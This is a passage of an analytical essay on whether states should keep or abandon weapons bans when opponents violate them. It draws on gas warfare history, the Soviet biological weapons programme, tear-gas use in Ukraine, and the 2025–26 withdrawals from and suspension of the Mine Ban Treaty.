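Mines are mainly a defensive weapon, so a defender has the most use for them, but it also bears most of the later harm. In the previous section's game, the ban gives a defender a positive b, while an invader's b is close to zero. By keeping to the ban, Ukraine would trade the safety of its soldiers now for the safety of its civilians later, and Russia's violations don't change that trade-off much.

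### What the evidence settles

The historical record shows that an army can defend itself without anti-personnel mines. It also suggests that the mines help modestly, and most when the enemy attacks on foot or clears mines by hand. Both happen in Ukraine, so the ICRC goes too far in calling the mines obsolete. Anti-vehicle mines are clearly worth having, and the treaty lets its parties keep them. A state probably gives up more by renouncing cluster shells than by renouncing anti-personnel mines, because cluster shells give their user a larger advantage, especially when ordinary shells are scarce.

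None of this puts a number on the soldiers that either ban would cost Ukraine. A few kinds of data would help:

- **Breaching times.** Armies could run trials with dummy mines and compare how long a unit takes to cross an anti-vehicle minefield with and without anti-personnel mines, while drones watch it in both cases. Repeating the trial in fog and under jamming would show when drones stop being a substitute.
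- **Causes of injury.** Military hospitals could record whether an anti-personnel mine, an anti-vehicle mine, a drone or a shell wounded each soldier. Neither army is likely to publish this during the war.
- **Grenades left per shell.** Ukraine promised to record where it fired the American shells. Deminers could count the unexploded grenades at a sample of those sites and divide by the number fired, allowing for any that people had already removed. That would largely resolve the dispute between 2.35% and 14%.
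- **Results by unit.** Ukraine's artillery records could show whether batteries with cluster shells stopped more attacks, or used fewer rounds to do it, than similar batteries without them.

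## Whether restraint or retaliation changes the opponent: evidence from chemical and biological weapons

A limit that weakens an army may still be worth keeping if the enemy keeps it in return, or worth dropping for a while if that would bring the enemy back to it. Chemical and biological weapons provide some of the best evidence on both possibilities. Over the past century, states have retaliated against gas attacks with gas, threatened to do so, and endured gas attacks without retaliating. The United States also gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built more of them.

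### Gas in the First World War

In April 1915 German troops released chlorine against the Allied lines at Ypres in Belgium. Germany had accepted the Hague Gas Declaration of 1899, which covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Bunn points out that the chlorine came from large cylinders rather than projectiles. France argued that the tear gas in its own projectiles was not harmful enough to count, and Germany argued that one of its gas shells was exempt because it also scattered shrapnel.

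Britain replied with chlorine at Loos in September 1915. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and France and Britain were firing their own by 1918. This retaliation did not bring either side back to the rule. By 1918 soldiers at the front were permanently exposed to small amounts of gas, and high commands had left the decision to fire chemical shells to officers in the field, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. When the Red Cross committee appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives.

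Matching the enemy's use of gas did help each army in a narrower way, by ending the one-sided attacks that commanders feared would harm their troops' health and morale. Masks and training then made gas much less deadly. British figures list 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 (3.3%) died, although The Trench notes that the official statistics left out whole categories of victims. The result is close to the prisoner's dilemma outcome in which both sides break the limit, and both would have been better off if neither had started.

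Diplomats nearly failed to restore the ban on gas after the war. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that states could forbid gas attacks on cities but not on enemy forces. Elihu Root, an American delegate and former secretary of state, proposed a complete ban the same day, against the advice of his own country's experts. The resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but most of its wording on gas went into the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

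### A ban that allowed a reply

Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined the Protocol with a reservation. Under the usual version, the Protocol would "cease to be binding" towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observes that such a clause, if fully applicable, would reduce the Protocol to a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first.

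The reservation went further than the law of reprisals, which requires a state to stop retaliating once the enemy complies. Read literally, the reservation released a state from the Protocol for the rest of the war. That reading makes it a version of the harshest threat in the repeated game, in which one violation ends the limit forever.

The right to retaliate also covered whole alliances. A gas attack on one ally could free all the others to retaliate against any member of the enemy coalition. SIPRI thinks this made states more cautious about using gas first, but also meant that chemical war would spread much more widely if anyone did.

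Governments also disagreed about whether the Protocol banned tear gas in war. A state could therefore use tear gas believing it was lawful, and its enemy could then consider itself free of every obligation under the Protocol, including the ban on lethal gas. SIPRI argues that by the 1970s customary law had made the reservations largely obsolete, and that a state could claim little more than the right to a proportionate reply in kind.

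### Why armies did not use gas in Europe

In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps, but no army used gas on the European battlefields. When the war began, Britain and France declared that they would observe the Geneva Protocol if Germany did, and Germany promised the same.

The simplest explanation is deterrence. Bunn draws on Major Frederic Brown, an American officer who examined many of the British internal papers. Britain considered using gas if all other weapons failed to stop an invasion, but Brown concluded that fear of German retaliation was the main restraint. He thought the same fear restrained Germany, along with its leaders' dislike of gas and a lack of readiness to use it. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" for any gas attack on an Allied country. The year before, his secretary of war had wanted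 to say nothing, apparently because the United States was not yet prepared to carry out such a threat.

Gas attacks elsewhere in those years fit this explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. Ethiopia joined the Protocol only weeks before Italy invaded, and membership didn't protect it.

Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific in 1945. Japan could by then do little to retaliate, and American planners considered gas as a way to end the war quickly, but the joint chiefs never recommended it to the president. Bunn thinks that military men's personal and institutional distaste for gas probably played a major role, and that Roosevelt's public promise never to use it first would have been an obstacle in any case.

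Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) explains such restraint by military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. Legro compares three limits that Britain and Germany both had reasons to keep in 1939: on gas, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, and on the bombing of civilians. Only the limit on gas survived. Both governments could retaliate in all three cases, so fear of retaliation alone doesn't explain the difference. Legro argues that British airmen and German submariners had built their services around the attacks that the limits forbade, whereas neither army had made gas part of its preferred way of fighting.

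Two accidents illustrate how a military's response to a provocation depended on whether it wanted to use the weapon. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain, whose air force already wanted to bomb cities, bombed Berlin the following night. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari destroyed an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, and the gas injured hundreds of people. The Allies, whose armies did not want to use gas, worked out what had happened and did not retaliate.

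Richard Price gives more weight to stigma. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he traces the idea that gas is different in kind from other weapons to the Hague declaration, which states agreed to before anyone had used modern gas on a large scale. Leaders still treated gas as a separate category even while they were burning cities with incendiary bombs. On this view, we need to explain why leaders feared chemical retaliation in particular, because the prospect of equally terrible retaliation by other means did not stop the bombing.

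These explanations largely overlap. An army that dislikes gas neglects to prepare for it, and an unprepared army has more to fear from a gas war. Brown thought the treaties played a modest part by strengthening the existing dislike of gas and providing an excuse for not preparing. The Versailles Treaty had also banned Germany from making the weapon. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between Britain and Germany, and distaste more of the American restraint in 1945. The lesson for a government choosing between restraint and retaliation is mixed. The threat to retaliate seems to have mattered, but it was easier to rely on because both sides had spent the previous twenty years treating gas as a weapon they would rather not use.

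### Iraq and Iran

Iran and Iraq had both belonged to the Geneva Protocol for around half a century when they went to war in 1980. Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and added nerve agents in 1984, and its attacks caused tens of thousands of casualties. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

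Iraq faced little penalty for using chemical weapons against Iran. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had injured Iranian soldiers, but the Security Council avoided naming Iraq for another two years. In May 1988, after the chemical attack on Halabja, the Council passed a resolution calling on both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons. The United States went on sharing intelligence with Iraq because it did not want Iran to win.

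Nobody has established that Iran answered Iraq's gas attacks with its own. UN experts examined Iraqi soldiers with chemical injuries in 1987 but could not determine how they had been injured, and Iraq's own gas may have blown back. American officials suggested in 1988 that Iran shared the blame for the gas attack on Halabja, but later evidence points to Iraq alone. Late in the war, Iran built the capacity to make chemical weapons, which it acknowledged after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its leaders gave religious reasons for not using gas, but they had little of it for most of the war, so it's hard to tell how much of the restraint was a choice.

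Iran's restraint did not change Iraq's behavior. Iraq used more gas as the war went on, and in 1988 gas helped it recover territory. Fear of chemical missile attacks on Tehran was probably one reason Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer. A supporter of matching could reasonably argue that Iran suffered because it lacked a deterrent.

Iraq's next war gives that argument some support. In January 1991 Iraq still had a large chemical arsenal, but it did not use it against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. The United States had warned of the gravest consequences if Iraq used chemical weapons. It could have carried out that threat without using them itself, because the coalition could have destroyed the Iraqi government by conventional means and the United States also had nuclear weapons. A few months after the war, President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical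 weapons, even for retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Iraq may have held back for other reasons, since the air campaign had disrupted its army and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Still, the two wars together suggest that Iraq responded to its opponent's power to punish it, and that the punishment didn't have to involve the same weapon.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

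On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and he did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon's public reason was that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His administration also had more calculating reasons:

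- Disease takes days to disable anyone, and weather affects how far it spreads, so the weapons were of little use in a battle. American trials had shown that they could work over large areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for destruction on that scale.
- The nuclear arsenal could also deter a biological attack, so the country did not need germs to answer germs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an option to retaliate in kind, but Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, supported ending the programme.
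- Biological weapons were potentially cheap. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that the United States had no interest in showing poorer countries how to build a weapon that could threaten it.
- The government was under political pressure. Its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism abroad, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas.

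Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. The same policy review led him to renounce the first use of lethal gas and seek ratification of the Geneva Protocol, but he kept a stockpile for retaliation. The reservation his administration proposed to the Senate in 1970 likewise kept the right to retaliate with gas but not with biological weapons. The United States therefore adopted unconditional restraint on biological weapons and conditional restraint on chemical weapons in the same announcement and towards the same rival.

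The unconditional decision helped produce a treaty. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union resisted it because it wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. Soviet negotiators changed their position in 1971, and many states signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The Geneva Protocol already banned the use of biological weapons. The convention bans developing, making and keeping them, but it does not provide for routine inspections.

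The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The programme, which also included military laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

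### Did restraint fail?

The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 did not lead the Soviet Union to give up its own. The Soviet programme expanded afterwards, but it is less clear that American restraint was the cause. The programme was already decades old, and ambitious Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that the new genetics would produce better weapons. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly cheating too. Keeping the means to retaliate in kind did not make the Soviet Union disarm either. The United States kept a chemical stockpile for that purpose, and the Soviet Union still built up a very large one.

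The United States also lost little by its restraint. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines and protective equipment might have, and Nixon's policy allowed research on those. The threat of nuclear retaliation remained the main deterrent throughout, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States. Keeping the limit against an opponent that cheated was therefore probably no worse than matching its violation, as in the version of the game where the limit protects its user. The result might have been different if the United States had neglected defensive research because it trusted the treaty, or if it had had no other deterrent.

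Secret cheating also creates a problem for matching, because tit-for-tat can copy only the moves it sees. The repeated game shows how much detection matters. With the usual scores, one round of cheating gains the opponent 2 points. Suppose that the restrained side notices a violation with probability q and then abandons the limit forever. If it does notice, the opponent loses 2 points in each later round, and it can expect p/(1 − p) of those, where p is again the chance of another round. Cheating doesn't pay when

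q × p/(1 − p) ≥ 1, which gives q ≥ (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.8, the opponent can expect four more rounds, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If p is 0.5, detection has to be certain. Fairly weak monitoring can therefore work between rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time.

That result depends on assumptions that did not hold in the Soviet case. The United States suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk and raised it with Moscow in 1980, but it couldn't prove a violation and did not restart its own programme. A threat to restart would also have meant little to Soviet officials who believed that the Americans had never stopped. Inspections would have helped with both problems, because they can expose a violation or reassure the other side that there isn't one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention, included them.

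### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees that later convention, and Russia and Ukraine both belong to it. The convention forbids using riot control agents such as CS, the common police tear gas, as a method of warfare.

Three OPCW missions have confirmed that CS was present on the Ukrainian battlefield. Two laboratories, working separately, found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). In the second mission, several grenades from dugouts all contained CS or related compounds (OPCW, 2025). The third mission also found very low levels on the remains of a drone (OPCW, 2025).

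None of these reports names who used the gas. The OPCW's staff had a mandate to establish whether the grenades were at the front line. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes them as saying the mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from". Fernando Arias explained in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that member states had given his staff a standing power to identify perpetrators only in Syria.

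Ukraine has therefore tried to identify those responsible itself, with the OPCW's help. In November 2026 it reported to the other members that a Russian drone had dropped a tear-gas grenade into a trench in September 2024. The investigators found a video of a grenade attack posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, and their inquiry is the first to link the use of CS tear gas to Russia's military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Russia's envoy replied that the report rests on a fabricated post. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW considers Ukraine's handling of the evidence to meet its standards. That lends more support to the laboratory findings than to the claim about who dropped the grenade.

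Other evidence points to Russia. A Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Dutch and German intelligence services concluded in July 2025 that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons, a finding that Britain cited in its *Statement to the 110th session of the executive council of the OPCW*. Ukraine now counts about 14,000 incidents since 2022 and says that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. These figures come from one side in the war, but a pattern of Russian use seems well established.

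There is less public evidence for the use of chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, than for CS. The United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin, and the UK government (2024) said it was confident in that finding. The three OPCW missions confirmed only CS.

Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of the same thing. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *МИД* (2026) that Russia sent the OPCW about 40 notes on alleged Ukrainian use in three years. Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, cites Russia's envoy for one claim in those notes, that Ukrainian forces fired chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Ukraine calls the accusations entirely unfounded. Russia asked for an OPCW visit in July 2025, and Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, reports that Moscow expects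 one in 2027. Until outside experts have examined some evidence, Russia's accusations remain unproven and don't have the same standing as those against Russia.

### Why Ukraine would gain little from a reply in kind

Russian drones drop gas grenades mainly to force soldiers out of their shelters, according to *Statement by the delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2026). Russian troops can then shoot them in the open. This is a real advantage in trench warfare, but Ukraine can lawfully pursue the same end with weapons such as explosive drones and artillery, and masks give its soldiers some protection. As in 1918, masks would also limit what Ukraine could achieve by using gas itself.

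Ukrainian use of tear gas is unlikely to make Russia stop using it. Russia began using it against an army that it accuses of doing the same, so its officials would probably present a Ukrainian reply as proof of their claims. Russia could also respond with something worse, and it has a larger chemical industry than Ukraine.

By using gas itself, Ukraine would risk the support that its restraint has helped to win, and it could hardly lead the campaign against Russia's use. In November 2025 the convention's members elected Ukraine to the OPCW's Executive Council and again denied Russia a seat (Ukrinform's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council, Russia fails again*). By March 2026 donors had given €8.2 million to an OPCW fund that helps Ukraine protect its people and collect evidence. A year after the vote, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using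 riot control agents and asked for the perpetrators to be identified (Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026)).

The campaign has not stopped Russia so far. Ukraine's count of incidents rose from more than 10,000 in late 2025 to more than 12,500 in March 2026 and more than 14,000 that November. Ukraine's restraint is justified mainly because retaliation would achieve so little, and there is no sign yet that restraint is persuading Russia. However, Russia still denies the violation instead of defending a right to use gas, so other governments can keep holding it to a rule it claims to accept.

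### A century of wars in one dataset

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, looked for a general pattern in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he rated each side's compliance separately on issues including gas, prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and conduct at sea. The ratings ranged from full compliance to none, based on how often a side broke the rules and how seriously.

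The two sides tended to behave alike, and when one broke a rule badly, the other usually did too. The link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty, which fits Morrow's view that a treaty helps enemies by making clear what counts as a violation and what response to expect. After accounting for the enemy's conduct, ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but not by other governments.

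States had one of their best compliance records on chemical and biological weapons and a much worse one on civilians. Morrow argues that this is because a government can control its gas shells, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or a prisoner. An enemy that can't tell a government's policy from its soldiers' crimes may retaliate against a violation that nobody ordered. The threat of retaliation can also do little to restrain soldiers who ignore their own commanders.

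These results support the idea that reciprocity operates in war, but they don't show that retaliation restores compliance. The same correlation would appear if one side's violations provoked the other's and both then continued, as happened with gas after 1915. It could also arise because bitter wars make both armies behave badly. The effect of ratification is hard to interpret too, because governments that intend to obey a rule are more likely to ratify it. Many of the states that obeyed the ban on gas may also have had no gas to use.

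### When a threat can work

A threat is most useful against an opponent who has so far observed the limit and has something to lose. Britain and Germany were in that position in 1940, and Iraq probably was in 1991. The threatened response has to be painful and believable, but it need not involve the forbidden weapon. A state with strong conventional forces or powerful allies can therefore renounce a weapon completely and still deter its use. The choice is much harder for a country with neither, such as Iran in the 1980s.

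Once an opponent uses a weapon routinely, the evidence that retaliation will make it stop is weak. Gas attacks continued for three and a half years after Ypres, although both sides retaliated throughout. A government facing such an opponent will usually gain more from protective equipment and lawful ways to offset the opponent's advantage. It should judge retaliation in kind by its direct military value, which is small for gas used against troops with masks.

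Detection is the most useful investment against an opponent that cheats in secret. The Soviet biological programme ran for almost two decades after the 1972 convention before a defector exposed its scale. A threat to match it could have worked only if American officials had been able to prove the violation and Soviet officials had believed the United States was keeping its own promise.

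## What leaving a rule does to the rule: Ukraine and the mine ban

A state that can't bring its opponent back to a rule may leave the rule itself. Unlike a reprisal, an exit has no built-in end point, and it affects states that have no part in the conflict. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty. These were the first withdrawals from either treaty. Ukraine, which could not leave while at war, declared the mine ban suspended.

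### The exits

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a small country needed them to stop a large attacking force. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland did not face this choice because they had never joined the convention.

Twelve days later, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers recommended leaving the mine ban. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. All five countries' parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities.

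| State | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The five governments cited the "security situation in our region", as ABC News reports. None claimed that an attack was imminent, and Finland's prime minister said there was no immediate military threat. They left early partly because the treaty requires six months' notice and prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the country is at war. Russia's final build-up around Ukraine became public less than four months before the invasion of February 2022, so a government that waited for a similar warning would give notice too late.

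The countries leaving the mine ban have different plans for anti-personnel mines. Lithuania and Finland said in 2025 that they intended to start production, and a Lithuanian deputy minister spoke of spending hundreds of millions of euros on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines combined. Poland plans to make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, and a deputy defence minister said it might export some to Ukraine. If the mine ban still binds Ukraine, accepting them would violate it. When the exits were first proposed, Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines.

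All five countries say they will keep observing the law of war and protecting civilians. Finland has said it won't lay mines in peacetime, and Polish officials say they would lay theirs only if a Russian attack looked likely. The five also remain parties to the older protocol on mines that binds the United States, so they must fence and guard any minefield that contains long-lasting anti-personnel mines. These limits are much weaker than the ban, and a later Finnish government could change the peacetime policy.

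Leaving may also complicate the defence of these countries. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, Canada leads the NATO force in Latvia, and Britain leads the one in Estonia. All three are still bound by the mine ban, which forbids helping others use mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) asks what Canada will do now that allies on NATO's eastern flank plan to lay mines again. A Canadian officer could fight beside Latvian troops who use mines, but probably could not order or help plan a minefield.

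### How Ukraine suspended the treaty

Ukraine's army inherited millions of Soviet mines and was slow to get rid of them. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two Ukrainian defence ministry lawyers writing in a personal capacity, give the figures in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The stockpile fell from 6.4 million in 2006 to 5.6 million in 2015 and 3.4 million in 2020. Ukraine therefore destroyed about 2.2 million mines while it was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the treaty's members to address what happens when a nonsignatory that uses mines attacks a member. The lawyers say nobody responded.

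The suspension itself took about three weeks:

1. On 29 June 2025 Zelenskyy signed a decree that put into effect a decision of the National Security and Defense Council. The foreign ministry had proposed the decision, and the decree spoke of withdrawal.
2. On 15 July parliament passed a law that provided for suspension instead. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted for it and none against. Zelenskyy signed it the same day.
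3. On 17 July the law entered into force.
4. On 18 July Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records.
5. On 21 July the Secretary-General told the other parties that Ukraine had suspended the treaty "as of July 17", according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

Ukraine deliberately switched from withdrawal to suspension. Under Article 20(3), a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, when Ukraine would have had much less use for it. In its explanatory note to parliament, the government gave a different reason, that Ukraine shared the treaty's aims and intended to comply again later. Suspension would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat to Ukraine's independence had passed.

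### The appeal to changed circumstances

Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Ukraine pointed to Russia's invasion and its mass use of mines. The explanatory note also cited an alleged Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation and the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that war alone would not be enough, because the Mine Ban Treaty was written to apply in war. They consider the collapse of the security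 system and the threat of genocide much more serious changes, but don't try to prove that these changes satisfy Article 62.

Robert Kolb's Lieber Institute article starts with the treaty's own terms. Kolb accepts the argument that a state free to withdraw completely must also be free to take the milder step of suspension. But a suspension on that basis would have to meet the same conditions as a withdrawal, so it would be valid and take effect only when the war ended, which would be no use to Ukraine.

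Kolb is less dismissive of Article 62 than most critics. No international tribunal has upheld a plea of fundamental change since the Vienna Convention took effect. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected one from Hungary, which wanted to abandon a dam project. But Kolb thinks the scale of this war could count as a fundamental change, and that Ukraine may have joined the mine ban on the unstated assumption that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against a country that used mines and had not signed. His reading also weakens Human Rights Watch's point that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, because he holds that Article 62 excludes only changes the parties actually foresaw, which would have to be proved.

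Ukraine's case is probably weaker on the requirement that the change of circumstances transform the obligation. The duty not to lay mines is the same in 2026 as it was in 2006. Keeping it has become more dangerous, but states wrote "under any circumstances" into the treaty because they expected that danger in some wars. Kolb raises a similar doubt on different grounds, suggesting that war might count as a change of circumstances for the treaty's disarmament duties, but hardly for its ban on use.

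Even if Ukraine's argument was sound, its procedure was defective. It dated its suspension from the day before it sent the notice, instead of allowing the usual three months for objections. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound, though he has some doubt about Article 62. He thinks Article 62 deserves more study because the UN has not dealt with that part of Ukraine's argument.

### How the other members responded

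Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Norwegian People's Aid. In its objection, Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, then called the suspension incompatible with both the treaty and the Vienna Convention. It said Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect and asked for a cooperative dialogue.

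The treaty's members took up the question in Geneva in December 2025. After difficult negotiations, they adopted a final report with the sentence "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". They also called on Ukraine, as a member, to engage further. The report's sentence is strong evidence of how the members understand their treaty, but it doesn't directly answer the argument from Article 62, which is not part of the treaty.

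No court has ruled on the dispute, and there seems to be no obvious way for one to hear it. Zavorotko and Plotnikov point out that a meeting of members has no power to judge violations, and say that Ukraine would hardly regard its opinion as authoritative after more than ten years of inaction. Ukraine has therefore faced no formal penalty. By June 2026 it had not filed its annual stockpile report, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged it to re-engage with the treaty.

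The members scheduled their next meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in Geneva, chaired by Zambia, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*. On the opening day, the vice-president of the ICRC (2026) called for condemnation of any use of the mines, by anyone, in any circumstances. No final report from the meeting appears to be public yet.

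### Ukraine's own use of mines

In December 2025 Landmine Monitor (2025) reported "increasing indications" that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 edition, published on 24 November, found that Ukraine had used them.

Ukrainian units have posted material on social media that appears to show mines in use, and in early 2025 news reports showed soldiers handling American ones. Some of the newer devices appear to have been delivered by drone (UN News (2025)). Human Rights Watch told the other members in June that multiple public sources suggest companies and individuals in Ukraine are making mines for the army. *Киев нарушает Оттавскую конвенцию* (Balakirev (2026)), the Russian state broadcaster's account of the 2026 edition, adds that a volunteer group called DrukArmy has 3D-printed mines in quantity since the summer of 2025, and that Ukraine officially denies production.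 Russian state media have an obvious interest in the story, but the general claim about production matches the earlier one from Human Rights Watch.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Human Rights Watch among the organisations that oversee the Monitor, so these sources are less independent than they look. Mine Action Review goes further than either, calling Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines the most serious violations in the treaty's history, while stressing that Russia uses them on a far greater scale. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many mines Ukraine has laid.

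Some of this happened before the suspension. Indications that Ukraine used mines go back to 2024, and the treaty already forbade it to accept the American mines that President Biden approved that November. Ukrainian forces were also alleged to have scattered small PFM mines in 2022. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate but has not reported any result. It had also missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile. The law of July 2025 was therefore partly an attempt to make existing conduct lawful, and it can't have caused any earlier use.

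Even a valid suspension would not release Ukraine from the older protocol on mines, to which it and Russia both belong. Under that protocol, anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft must be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a back-up that makes nearly all of those that fail to do so harmless within 120 days. It isn't publicly known whether 3D-printed mines meet that standard.

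### Is the ban weaker now?

Three states joined the treaty while five left, so the number of parties has fallen from 164 to 162. The Marshall Islands and Tonga probably gave up very little by joining, because neither is likely to need a minefield. NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026) notes that Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory. Lebanon accepted an unconditional rule that its neighbour and most likely opponent, Israel, had declined, which is the opposite of what Kostenko recommends. It may not have given up much either, since it has long had to clear mines laid by others and its army is poorly placed to defend a border with mines.

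Members are also still carrying out the treaty. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and that Croatia finished clearing its mines in March 2026.

The signs of erosion are more serious than the change in membership. For most of the treaty's history, the main producers and users were outside it. The 2025 Monitor listed 12 countries, all non-members, that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. Lithuania, Finland and Poland would bring the list to 15, not counting Ukrainian workshops. Of the five governments that the 2026 edition names as new users (Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran), only Ukraine's has accepted the ban. Norwegian People's Aid, citing the Monitor, reported in December 2025 that use had reached its highest recorded level since 2011.

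It is harder to show that the exits caused any of this. Myanmar, North Korea and Iran were using mines before anyone left. The 2026 edition reports new use by non-government groups in 12 countries, all of which the 2025 edition had also named. These lists show no sign that the exits have encouraged armed groups to use mines, but they record only whether a group used mines, not how many it used.

Imitation among governments looks more likely. Four of the five withdrawing countries acted jointly, and Finland followed within two weeks. Zavorotko and Plotnikov call the five withdrawals "arguably the last straw" for Ukraine, which is fairly direct evidence that one exit made another easier. But all six countries could have been responding to the same threat rather than copying each other. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension.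 Norway's border with Russia is short and mostly Arctic, so it needs mines less than Finland does, but its choice shows that bordering Russia isn't enough by itself to make a country leave.

No government far from Russia has left the mine ban so far, so the erosion is regional. The precedent would be better tested in another dispute. If Thailand or Cambodia left the treaty or declared a suspension because of the other's alleged mines, that would be much stronger evidence of damage than Poland's exit. The damage would look limited if Ukraine resumed compliance after the war.

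### What Ukraine kept

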